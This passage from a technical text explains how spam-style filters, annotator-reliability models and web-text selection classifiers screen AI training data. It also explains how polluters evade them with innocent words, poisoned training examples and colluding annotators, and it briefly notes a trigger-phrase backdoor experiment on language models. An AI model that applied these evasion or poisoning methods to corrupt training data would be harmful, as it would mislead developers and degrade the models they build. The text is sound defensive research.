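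The second change concerned messages with strong evidence both for and against spam. Suppose a message has five tokens with a spam probability of 0.99 and three with 0.01. In naive Bayes, the three low tokens cancel three of the high ones, and the remaining two give odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, that the message is spam. The message is scored as almost certain spam even though three of its tokens are strong evidence that it isn't.

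Robinson instead used a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for combining the results of separate experiments. It measures how surprising the product of the values would be if each were a random number between 0 and 1. Let Q(y, d) be the probability that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds y. For n tokens,

H = Q(−2 Σ ln f, 2n)
S = Q(−2 Σ ln(1 − f), 2n)
I = (1 + H − S) / 2.

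H is close to 0 when many tokens are typical of legitimate mail, and S is close to 0 when many are typical of spam. The final score, I, is close to 1 for clear spam and close to 0 for clearly legitimate mail. For the message with eight tokens, H is 0.034 and S is about 0.0001, so I is 0.52. The SpamBayes program marked messages with scores near 0.5 as uncertain and left the user to decide. A typical example was spam that one friend had forwarded to another, which had also confused the filter of Sahami and colleagues.

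According to Robinson, this method agreed with human judgement more consistently than naive Bayes did in tests on large collections of mail. He thought the reason might be that it responds differently to related words, but said that nobody knew. For a dataset, the middle band identifies which items human reviewers should spend their time on.

### Tokens in a dataset

Besides tags, a filter can use words in captions, parts of file names, the domains that host the files and the names of uploaders as tokens. Graham's 2003 filter shows how to combine them. It marked each token with the part of the message it came from, so it counted "free" in the subject line (spam probability 98%) separately from "free" in the body (65%). In the same way, "beach" can have one weight in a file name and another in a caption, and a domain can have one weight as the source of an image and another when a description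 mentions it.

Separate counts make many tokens rare. Graham's vocabulary grew from 23,000 tokens to 187,000 when he marked tokens by position and kept capital letters and exclamation marks. For a token with no history, his filter checked less specific versions, such as the same word without the exclamation mark, and used the one with the most extreme probability. A dataset filter could similarly fall back from an unfamiliar subdomain to the main domain.

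Names of uploaders and domains work like a blacklist that the filter compiles by itself. They are strong evidence against a polluter who keeps using the same account or server, but they don't help with one who has just registered a new one. Words also become less useful over time. Fawcett describes a burst of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards with pictures of wanted Iraqi officials. Within months, few of the words peculiar to that campaign had any predictive value. A filter trained on last year's pollution will miss a new campaign with a different vocabulary until somebody finds and labels some examples.

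### The BibSonomy challenge

The best public test of these methods on falsified tags comes from BibSonomy, a site where people save and tag web links and references to academic publications. Spammers used it to attract visitors to advertising pages and to raise their search rankings, which depended partly on how many sites linked to the pages. BibSonomy's operators at the University of Kassel labelled its users by hand as spammers or legitimate, then released the data for a competition at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD (2008).

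The training data covered 31,715 users, of whom 29,248 were spammers. Contestants had to classify users instead of individual posts because spammers often mixed in harmless links to hide their spamming. The test data, from a later period, contained 7,205 users. Only 171 of them were legitimate, according to Neubauer and Obermayer (2008), *Predicting Tag Spam Examining Cooccurrences, Network Structures and URL Components*.

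Chanju Kim and Kyu-Baek Hwang entered a naive Bayes classifier that used whether a user had ever used each tag and how many web links and publication references the user had. From more than 425,000 tags, they first removed those that did not occur in the test data, because tags that spammers had stopped using could not help. They then kept the 500 with the highest mutual information. In their trials, accuracy fell when they used more than 1,000 tags, probably because the classifier was fitting chance patterns in the training data. They had also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, which performed much worse.

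Removing tags that were missing from the test data is legitimate because it requires no knowledge of who the spammers are. A developer screening a finished dataset can do the same, but a site that must judge each post as it arrives cannot.

The entry from Toine Bogers and Antal van den Bosch compared users with one another. It used language models, which in this case were simply tables of how often each user wrote each word, adjusted with frequencies from the whole collection so that no word had a probability of zero. The difference between two tables P and Q was their Kullback-Leibler divergence,

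D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log [ P(w) / Q(w) ],

summed over all words w. It is zero when the tables are identical. For each new user, the program found the 195 most similar users in the training data and averaged their labels, giving the closest ones more weight. Using only the new user's tags worked better than adding the titles, descriptions and web addresses.

The winners, Anestis Gkanogiannis and Theodore Kalamboukis, treated everything a user had posted as one document and used a vocabulary of 480,062 words. Their classifier added up a weight for each word, as naive Bayes does, but it set the weights jointly. It started from the difference between the average spammer and the average legitimate user, then repeatedly corrected the weights to reduce its mistakes on the training data.

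*ECML PKDD Discovery Challenge 2008* (Hotho, Benz and colleagues, 2008) ranked the 13 entries by AUROC. The table also includes contestants' scores on held-out training data and a simple measure that Neubauer and Obermayer tested. This measure finds the share of known spammers among the users of each tag, then averages those shares over a user's tags.

| Method | AUROC on data set aside | AUROC on test data |
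|---|---|---|
| Winner: joint weights for all words | 0.962 | 0.980 |
| Naive Bayes with 500 tags (third place) | 0.968 | 0.939 |
| Language models | 0.978 | 0.936 |
| Average share of spammers per tag | 0.839 | 0.926 |

The test had so few legitimate users that the difference between naive Bayes and the language models is too small to matter. The winner's lead is larger, but its cause is unclear because the winning program both used much more text and set its weights differently. The exact training procedure probably mattered little, since a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 0.976 on the same words.

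The simple average came close to the two more elaborate methods and beat Neubauer and Obermayer's own entry, which combined many features and scored 0.914. They had chosen its settings on a part of the training data that turned out to be unlike the test data. Their result and the shifts in the table suggest that a screen's scores on old and new data can easily differ by several points.

AUROC also doesn't show how many legitimate users the screens would have flagged. Bogers and van den Bosch reported a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 97.5% on the test data, which contained 7,034 spammers and 171 legitimate users. These figures imply that the program flagged about 107 legitimate users, or 63% of them. Precision was high only because almost all the users were spammers; flagging everyone would have given 97.6%. In most training datasets, polluted items are a small minority, so a false positive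 rate of 63% would make a screen useless, although a stricter cut-off would have lowered that rate.

### Filters that select web text

Developers of language models use close relatives of these filters to choose web pages for training. In 2020, OpenAI selected pages for GPT-3 with logistic regression, which adds up token weights like naive Bayes but fits all the weights together. This keeps the filter from double-counting evidence when two words always appear together. OpenAI trained it with curated text, including Wikipedia and books, as the good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the other class.

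Many later pipelines use fastText, a text classifier from Facebook's research laboratory. It can use single words and n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Each word or n-gram has a learned list of numbers. The program averages these lists over the page and applies a linear classifier to the result, so the page's score depends on the average weight of its words and n-grams. A false statement of 20 words on a page of 1,000 words therefore contributes only about 2% of the average. DataComp-LM, a public research project of 2024, trained a fastText filter to distinguish ordinary web pages from answers written for chatbot training and popular explanations on Reddit, then kept roughly the highest-scoring tenth.

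DSIR, a selection method that Stanford researchers published in 2023, is even closer to naive Bayes. It hashes every word and word pair into one of 10,000 numbered slots, which keeps the frequency table small. It then compares each slot's frequency in a target collection, such as Wikipedia and books, with its frequency in the raw web data. A page's importance weight is the probability of its slots under the target frequencies divided by their probability under the raw frequencies. Because DSIR treats the slots as independent, the logarithm of this weight is a sum of one term per word or word pair, like the log odds in naive Bayes. Pages with higher weights are more likely to enter the training set.

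BibSonomy's operators supplied known spammers as training examples for the spam filter. These text filters instead learn to recognise writing that resembles an encyclopedia, a book or a helpful answer, so a well-written page of false facts can pass them.

Measurements from 2026 fit this explanation, though they cover whole cleaning pipelines and not these classifiers alone. The code-cleaning pipeline tested by Zhang and colleagues removed only a slightly larger share of Poison Fountain's faulty code than of ordinary code. The quality filters in the simulation by Graf and colleagues stopped most of the planted comments, but this doesn't show that they distinguished planted comments from other text, because a filter that keeps one page in ten would remove 90% of planted text even if it removed pages at random.

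A developer could instead train the same kind of classifier on known pollution, which should work well against material with a fixed signature. All 250 documents in the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues contained the same trigger phrase, so a filter trained on a few of them would give that phrase a very high weight and catch the rest. Without those examples, the filter would have no basis for flagging the phrase.

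### A plausible tag on the wrong picture

A filter that uses only text gives the same score to any two items with the same text. It therefore cannot distinguish a photograph of a beach tagged "beach" from a photograph of a car park with the same tag, however much training data it has. Because the false tag contains no suspicious words, the polluter does not need to add innocent ones to disguise it.

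Graham met the same problem in e-mail. One of the four spam messages his filter missed used neutral text to ask him to look at a home page the sender claimed to have finished. The link led to an advertisement for pornography. He suggested having a program inspect the linked page. Bogers and van den Bosch considered doing this for BibSonomy, but decided that downloading more than two million bookmarked pages was impractical and would probably make a live filter too slow.

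Several attacks described earlier leave the text equally ordinary. The Homer Simpson recordings on Soulseek had the artist names and album titles of the original records. The mismatched captions in the Nightshade experiments described common objects in common words. In the FLIP attack, a false "deer" label was the same token as the label on thousands of correctly labeled deer images. A filter might still catch such items by uploader name or source domain if those appeared in its training data. Otherwise, a screen has to examine the picture or recording itself.

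## How polluters get past a Bayesian filter

A polluter who knows that a Bayesian filter is in use can evade it by adding innocent tokens to an item until they outweigh the suspicious ones. He can also corrupt the examples the filter learns from, so that it misjudges items other people post as well.

### Outweighing the suspicious tokens

The photo-sharing filter gave an upload tagged "free-download" and "wallpaper" odds of 6.67 of being bad, or a probability of 0.87. Suppose the uploader adds "picnic" and "grandma", and each of these tags is four times as common on good uploads as on bad ones. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so the odds become

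6.67 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.42,

and the probability drops to 0.29. A filter that deletes everything above 50% would now keep the upload. Lowering the threshold to 5% helps only a little, because the uploader then needs four such tags instead of two.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to spam to get it past a filter. Using half a million messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, they trained two filters, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy (logistic regression). They tested both on 10,000 later messages from different users. At the threshold used, each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

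| How the spammer picks the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words far more common in ordinary text than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Test messages: the first good words found | 59 | 20 |
| Test messages: the best good words found | 29 | 9 |

The ranges come from four collections of ordinary English, such as news articles and Usenet posts. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of these words that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. The attacks in the last two rows require an account behind the filter, so that the spammer can see which test messages arrive. Finding the first good words took 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, and finding the best took more than 60,000.

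The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it. But a spammer who could test it needed far fewer words to get a blocked message through, because it relied more heavily on a few tokens. The token it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

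Repeating a word can also help a polluter get past some filters. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that POPFile counted every occurrence of a word in a message, whereas SpamBayes counted each word once. If the photo-sharing filter worked like POPFile, writing "picnic" twice would help the uploader as much as finding a second innocent tag. A dataset filter can prevent this by counting each tag once per item.

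### Defences against added words

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence. They added good words to the spam in half of their test messages, gave that half to the filters as extra training data, and tested the filters on the other half. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam under attack, and maximum entropy blocked more than 99% less. After retraining, every filter blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as it had before the attack.

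This test favoured the defender because the spammer kept using the same list of 1,000 words after the filter had seen it, and the researchers chose the weight for the new examples that worked best on the test data. Retraining also requires somebody to find and label the spam that got through, and to do so faster than spammers can find new words.

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) tests a filter that splits each message into parts and flags the whole message if any part looks like spam, so innocent words in one part cannot offset suspicious words in another. The simplest version cuts the message in half, which works only if spammers put all the innocent words at the beginning or end. Another version sorts the words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups, wherever they appear in the message, and judges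 each group separately.

A stricter approach is to let no token count as evidence of innocence. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a logistic regression filter whose weights could not fall below zero. It flags a message when

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn ≥ b, with every w ≥ 0,

where x is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is a threshold that the filter learns. Adding a word can raise the sum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

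The non-negative filter was compared with an ordinary one on two public collections of e-mail, on the assumption that the spammer knew every weight. Seven added words got all the spam past the ordinary filter on the 2006 collection, and four were enough on the 2007 collection. No added words could get spam past the non-negative filter, but it was less accurate on unaltered mail.

| Filter and collection | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
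|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2006 | 96.5% | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Non-negative, 2006 | 82.6% | 0.912 | 0.820 |
| Ordinary, 2007 | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Non-negative, 2007 | 93.6% | 0.962 | 0.940 |

Fleshman and colleagues report that the best message-splitting filter had a precision of 0.772 and a recall of 0.743 under attack on the 2006 collection, so the non-negative filter did better on both.

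The loss of accuracy matters more when pollution is rare. About two thirds of the messages in both collections were spam. If the test messages had the same mix, the non-negative filter flagged about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007. Even with the 2007 result, only about one flag in nine would be correct in a dataset where 1% of items were polluted. False alarms occur because innocent tags can't lower the odds that the filter assigns. In the tag example, it gives an honest upload tagged "free-download" odds of 20 to 9 of being bad, however many innocent tags the upload also has.

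Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack. A spammer can still beat the non-negative filter by removing or disguising suspicious words, though this usually takes more effort than adding innocent ones.

### Whether neural filters share the weakness

Naive Bayes ignores word order and context, so a neural network that uses them might be harder to mislead. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six neural filters, including an LSTM, which reads a message word by word; a transformer, which relates all the words to one another; and DistilBERT, a small transformer already trained on general text.

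The researchers used the LSTM to score how spam-like each word was on its own. They then deleted up to 3% of the words in the collection, removing the most spam-like words from spam and the least spam-like from legitimate mail. In another attack, they inserted extra letters into such words. They also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chatbot model, write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The table gives accuracy for filters trained on the Enron collection of email from the early 2000s.

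| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Letters inserted | AI-written mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 65% | 64% | 46% |
| LSTM with attention | 99% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Simple dense network | 98% | 80% | 79% | 32% |
| Convolutional network | 99% | 78% | 77% | 40% |
| Transformer | 97% | 86% | 85% | 40% |
| DistilBERT | 97% | 81% | 64% | 71% |

All six filters therefore depended on a few telling words. Words chosen with the LSTM also worked against the other five, so an attacker doesn't need access to the filter he wants to beat. Replacing the words with synonyms did much less damage, leaving accuracy between 94% and 97%, partly because many of them had no synonym.

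Adding a single innocent sentence to spam, the test most like a good-word attack, had a smaller effect. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 91.2% for the dense network but by less than one percentage point for the LSTM and the transformer. One sentence is a weak attack compared with the hundred or more words in Lowd and Meek's experiments, so this result does not show that neural filters resist good words.

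Five of the six filters did worse than chance on the AI-written messages. This probably reflects their training data as much as their design, since they were trained on mail about twenty years older than the test messages. Hotoğlu and colleagues did not include naive Bayes, so their results can't show whether neural filters are more or less robust than Bayesian ones.

### Corrupting the filter's own training data

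A polluter can also make a filter reject good items. Suppose the tag "beach" appeared on 5 of the 1,000 bad uploads that moderators found and on 180 of the 9,000 good ones. An upload with only this tag has odds of 5 to 180 of being bad, a probability of 2.7%. The polluter now posts 100 obviously false uploads, each tagged "beach". The moderators mark them as bad, and the filter retrains. The odds for "beach" are now 105 to 180, a probability of 37%, and a filter that deletes anything above 5% starts removing genuine pictures of beaches. The polluter has enlarged the moderators' sample by only 1%, and every label in the sample is correct.

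Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, which combines evidence using Robinson's method. They assumed that an attacker could send messages that the victim would label as spam and use for training. Each attack message contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. When 101 such messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. That figure may include messages marked "unsure", which the researchers considered nearly as harmful as false alarms. A user who loses this much mail will probably switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

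The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of all messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail. Limiting each upload to 20 tags would prevent this version of the attack, but not one aimed at a few chosen tags.

A more focused attack on SpamBayes needed far fewer words. The researchers imagined a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification of that message changed in 60% of cases. They tried only 20 target messages, so the percentage is rough. Someone could use the same method to get one artist's pictures or one subject filtered out of a dataset.

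*Misleading Learners*, a later chapter by the same group, adds the reverse attack, which corrupts the training data so that spam reaches the inbox. Developers who take their examples of good text from websites anyone can edit are exposed to this kind of attack, because a polluter can try to get his own writing into those examples.

### Defences for the training data

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new training message before accepting it. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without the message, then compares how many mistakes each version makes on held-out mail with known labels. They ran this test five times per message, each time with 20 training messages and 50 held-out ones, and rejected any message that clearly made the filter worse.

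RONI caught all of the attack messages that contained whole dictionaries and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. But RONI could not detect the focused attack, because that attack harms a message that has not arrived yet and so is not in the held-out mail. It would probably also miss most backdoors and pollution aimed at one rare subject, because these barely affect overall accuracy.

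It also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate item needs several training runs, and it requires clean data to start from. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes Spam Filters* that if the pollution is already in the first training set, the defender would have to test an enormous number of possible clean subsets.

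Their own defence lets the filter keep two tables of word frequencies for spam instead of one. The probability of a spam message x is then

P(x | spam) = β1·P(x | table 1) + β2·P(x | table 2),

where β1 and β2 are the shares of spam that belong to each table. The program starts the second table from legitimate mail, because the attack messages resemble it. It estimates how likely each spam message is to belong to each table, recalculates the tables from those estimates, and repeats until they settle. A statistical test that penalises extra complexity decides whether the second table is worth having. If it is, the program discards the table whose messages look like legitimate mail, and most of the attack goes with it.

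Miller and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added up to 100,000 attack messages of ordinary length. When the attack arrived during retraining, their filter stayed about 90% accurate throughout, while the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes fell rapidly once there were more than 20,000 attack messages. When the attack was in the original training set, the new filter did far better than naive Bayes against large attacks but only about as well against small ones. Since 20,000 messages is two and a half times the amount of genuine spam, these results are mainly evidence about overwhelming attacks. The method also assumes that the legitimate examples are clean, and genuine spam of a new kind could end up in the second table.

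Two defences that need less computation had larger drawbacks. Nelson and colleagues tried resetting the thresholds after each training run, because an attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. SpamBayes then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure". Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and trust only words in a user's vocabulary that an outsider could not guess. This suits a private mailbox better than a public photo site, where anyone can count the tags.

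### From e-mail to tags and captions

Polluters can evade the filter as e-mail spammers do, by adding innocent words to offset suspicious ones, but an upload has so few tokens that two or three innocent ones can change its classification. Non-negative weights would stop innocent tokens from lowering the suspicion score, but the filter would still miss a false tag with no suspicious words, such as "beach" on a picture of a car park.

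The attacks that use test messages transfer less reliably from spam to training data. A spammer with a Hotmail account learned within minutes whether a message had arrived, but someone who pollutes a private training set may never learn which items the developer kept. If the filter is public, however, the polluter can run it locally as often as they like, so the results of Fleshman and colleagues, who assumed full knowledge of the weights, are the better guide.

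Retraining depends most on conditions particular to e-mail. Users see the spam that gets through and can report it the same day, so the filter soon has new labelled examples. Nobody routinely reads the captions in a training set, so a developer who wants labelled examples of pollution has to pay people to look for them. If they find the pollution after training, a better filter protects only the next model. But a developer can collect data for a year and run the latest filter over all of it before training.

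The risk to the filter's own training data depends on how the developer chooses the examples. If moderators check a random sample of uploads, a polluter has to make about 1% of all uploads to supply 1% of the sample. If the filter learns from user reports, he can post a few hundred bad items and report them himself, which gives him a much larger share of the examples. Limiting how many examples any one account can contribute would make this attack harder, if he can't easily open more accounts.

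## Judging the accounts and annotators behind the labels

Hundreds of false labels posted from one account form a pattern that no single label shows, so a screen can score the contributor instead of the item. On open sites, the score depends on what an account has posted and how its owner registered. For paid annotators, it depends mostly on how often each annotator agrees with others who labelled the same items.

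### Accounts that post false tags

Markines, Cattuto and Menczer (2009), in *Social Spam Detection*, tested six measures on users of BibSonomy, the bookmarking site behind the 2008 spam challenge. The most accurate was TagSpam. For each tag, it finds the share of the tag's users who are known spammers, then averages these shares across a post's tags. If 80% of the people who used "free-download" and 20% of those who used "wallpaper" were known spammers, a post with only those two tags scores 0.5.

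TagBlur measures how unrelated a post's tags are, since spammers often choose tags for their popularity alone. One spammer used two identities to post a Russian pornographic site with tags such as "music", "news" and "software". TagBlur is the average, over all pairs of tags in a post, of

1/(σ + ε) − 1/(1 + ε),

where σ is the similarity of the two tags on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from how people use them across the site, and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when σ is 0. With ε = 0.01, a post whose tags all have a similarity of 0.5 (perhaps "beach", "sea" and "sand") scores 0.97. If the similarities are 0.05, it scores 15.7.

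TagBlur doesn't need a list of known spammers, but it needs mostly honest tags to calculate tag similarities. If enough spammers use "software" and "sex" together, the measure will treat the two as related. It also cannot score a post with only one tag.

The other four measures were how closely the layout of the bookmarked pages resembled that of known spam pages, how many advertisements the pages carried, whether their text also appeared elsewhere, and what share of a user's links still worked.

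The full dataset covered 27,000 users, 25,000 of them spammers. Markines and colleagues drew a test sample of 500 users, half of them spammers, and used a separate 500 to calculate the tag statistics. They could compute all six measures for 431 of the test users. A program that combined the measures classified 98.4% of these correctly. It flagged 5 of 228 legitimate users, a false positive rate of 2.2%, and missed 2 of 203 spammers. The same kind of program using TagSpam alone was 94.7% accurate, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

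If only 1% of accounts were spammers, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. The sample also favoured users with many posts, who are easier to judge. TagSpam had an AUROC of 0.99 in this test, but a nearly identical measure that Neubauer and Obermayer tried in the challenge scored 0.926 on users from a later period. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of performance on new accounts.

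### Registration details and company kept

Krause, Schmitz and colleagues (2008), in *The Anti-social Tagger*, looked for spammers on the same site using information about the accounts. *The Social Bookmark and Publication Management System BibSonomy*, by Benz, Hotho and colleagues, summarises the experiment. The researchers used 25 features in four groups:

- profile details, such as digits in the user's name or e-mail address;
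- location, including how many known spammers had used the same internet address;
- activity, such as the delay between registration and the first post, which was often longer for spammers;
- content, mainly how many tags and links the user had in common with known spammers and with legitimate users.

They trained several classifiers on 17,202 users who had joined by the end of November 2007 and tested them on the 2,890 who joined in December. Only 100 of the test users were legitimate.

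| Classifier | Legitimate users flagged (of 100) | Spammers missed (of 2,790) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 603 | 0.906 |
| Logistic regression | 30 | 144 | 0.918 |
| Support vector machine | 53 | 23 | 0.936 |

The support vector machine had the highest AUROC but, at its default cut-off, flagged more than half of the legitimate users.

Profile, location and activity features each had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.75 when used alone. Overlap with known users' tags and links reached 0.927, nearly as high as all the features combined. A spammer can easily choose a more ordinary user name, but he has to keep posting the links he wants people to visit. Someone who pollutes a dataset has more freedom, because he can put false tags on any pictures.

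### Trusting users who agree with others

A site can also give more weight to users whose tags match other people's. In *Combating Spam in Tagging Systems*, Koutrika, Effendi and colleagues (2007) proposed giving each user a coincidence factor, the total number of times other users put the same tag on the same item as that user did. To rank items for a tag, the site scores each item by adding up the factors of the users who gave it that tag.

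Suppose two accounts tag a picture of a car park "beach", and one honest user gives the same tag to a picture of a beach. By a simple count, the car park ranks first. If the two accounts match only each other, each has a factor of 1, for a total of 2. If the honest user's other tags match other people's three times, that user has a factor of 3, so the beach ranks first. But if a third account also tags the car park "beach", each of the three accounts matches two others, so their total rises to 6 and the car park ranks first again.

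Koutrika and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 10,000 items and 1,000 users, each of whom applied ten tags. When bad users chose false tags independently, coincidence factors cut spam in search results to about half of what a simple count produced. But when bad users colluded by giving one item the same false tag, their factors rose, and so did the ranking of their other false tags.

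The simulation's settings show why collusion was effective. Honest users spread their tags over 250,000 correct combinations of item and tag, so an honest user's tags would match other people's only about 0.36 times on average. If 100 colluders each put one of their ten tags on the same target, each would match the 99 others and have a factor of about 99. The researchers suggested that moderators check users with unusually high factors.

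### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A developer who pays annotators can have several people label the same item and compare their answers. The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's reliability without knowing any of the correct answers. They developed the method for medical records.

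The Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to choose each label given the true label. With two labels, the matrix needs only two numbers: α, the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is yes, and β, the probability of answering "no" when the truth is no.

Suppose that toxic and harmless posts are equally common. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, marks a post as toxic. Two others, each right 60% of the time, mark it as harmless. The first answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the post is toxic. Each of the other answers is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if it is harmless, which makes 2.25 for the pair. The odds that the post is toxic are therefore

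9 / 2.25 = 4,

or a probability of 80%, even though the majority called it harmless. This is the naive Bayes calculation with annotators in place of tokens. It likewise assumes independence, meaning that annotators' errors on an item have no common cause.

The developer doesn't know the error rates in advance, so the program alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators:

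1. For each item, use the share of "yes" votes as a first guess of μ, the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Calculate each annotator's error rates as if these guesses were correct. With y = 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", α = Σ μy / Σ μ and β = Σ (1 − μ)(1 − y) / Σ (1 − μ), summed over the items. The average of μ gives the overall share of "yes" items.
3. Recalculate μ for each item from these error rates, as in the example above.
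4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Because the model accounts for the frequency of each label, it can overrule a majority even when no annotator is far better than the rest. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), by Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives it a probability of 11%. Only a fifth of all items belong to that category, and the dissenter is the most accurate of the three.

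*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the two methods in a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them hostile. The table gives the share of labels each method got right.

| Crowd | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile annotators | 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| Two hostile annotators | 5 | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Two hostile annotators | 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% |
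| No hostile annotators | 3 | 85.4% | 88.7% |

With three labels per item, replacing two mediocre annotators with hostile ones lowered the accuracy of majority voting by 4.2 percentage points but lowered that of Dawid-Skene by only 0.5. The simulated annotators made their errors independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes, so the test favours that method.

### Lazy and hostile annotators

A hostile annotator who always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions is as useful as a perfect one, provided that the developer knows to reverse the answers. An annotator who guesses is no use at all. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turned this distinction into a spammer score,

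S = (α + β − 1)²,

which is 0 for someone whose answers have nothing to do with the truth and 1 for someone whose answers reveal it completely.

| Annotator | α | β | α + β − 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually lies | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

Raykar and Yu use "spammer" only for annotators with scores near 0. The liar scores as highly as the careful annotator because squaring removes the minus sign, so a developer who wants to find hostile annotators should check the sign of α + β − 1 before squaring. Dawid-Skene reverses a liar's answers automatically. In the example above, a "no" from the liar would make "yes" nine times as likely.

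Accuracy alone can be misleading. If 95% of posts are harmless, an annotator who marks every post as harmless without reading it is right 95% of the time but scores 0 on Raykar and Yu's measure. Their program repeatedly removes annotators who seem to be guessing and re-estimates the labels from the rest. They report that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods while using far fewer annotators.

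With more than two labels, lies are harder to reverse. For C labels, the score compares the rows of the confusion matrix:

S = 1/(C(C − 1)) · Σ (α_ck − α_c′k)²,

summed over all pairs of true labels c and c′ and all given labels k. Suppose there are ten classes. An annotator who always replaces each label with the same wrong one, and never uses one wrong label for two classes, scores 1, and the developer can undo the substitution. Someone who picks a random wrong label each time scores only 0.012, because each answer merely rules out one class in ten.

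Some tests of "adversarial" annotators also simulate them with random answers. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced all the labels of up to half the annotators with random ones. Dawid-Skene generally did better when few annotators were affected, and item response models, a family of methods borrowed from exam scoring, did better when many were. These annotators were lazy by Raykar and Yu's definition, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who deliberately choose which false labels to give.

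A polluter who understands the model would label most items correctly. If he falsifies 100 of 10,000 labels and gets the rest right, his accuracy is 99%. When he gives a false "yes" and two honest annotators with 90% accuracy answer "no", the odds in favour of the false answer are 99 / (9 × 9), or about 1.2, so the model accepts it. A third honest "no" would reduce the odds to 0.14. More labels per item are therefore a good defence against a single careful liar, but the developer has to pay for them.

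### When colluders look reliable

The model can estimate annotators' accuracy only by comparing their answers. Suppose that three of five annotators agree to give the same false answer to every item, and the other two are honest and 90% accurate. The colluders win every initial vote, so the model estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the honest pair at 10%. It then reverses the honest pair's answers and counts them as further support for the false ones. The colluders need a majority only among the people who label the items they care about, not across the whole workforce.

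Even a minority can win if the honest annotators make many mistakes. Suppose three honest annotators are each 70% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and two others submit identical random answers. The program's first estimate of each person's accuracy is, on average, the share of all five votes that match that person's. A copier always matches himself and his partner, and half of the other three votes on average, so his estimate is

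(2 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.70.

An honest annotator matches himself, each honest colleague 58% of the time, and each copier half the time:

(1 + 2 × 0.58 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.63.

When the two groups disagree, the copiers' combined weight is (0.70/0.30)² = 5.4, while the three honest votes have a combined weight of only (0.632/0.368)³ = 5.1, even if they are unanimous. The copiers therefore decide every item, and at the next step the program rates them as perfect. The error occurs because the program assumes the votes are independent, so it counts one random answer as two separate pieces of evidence.

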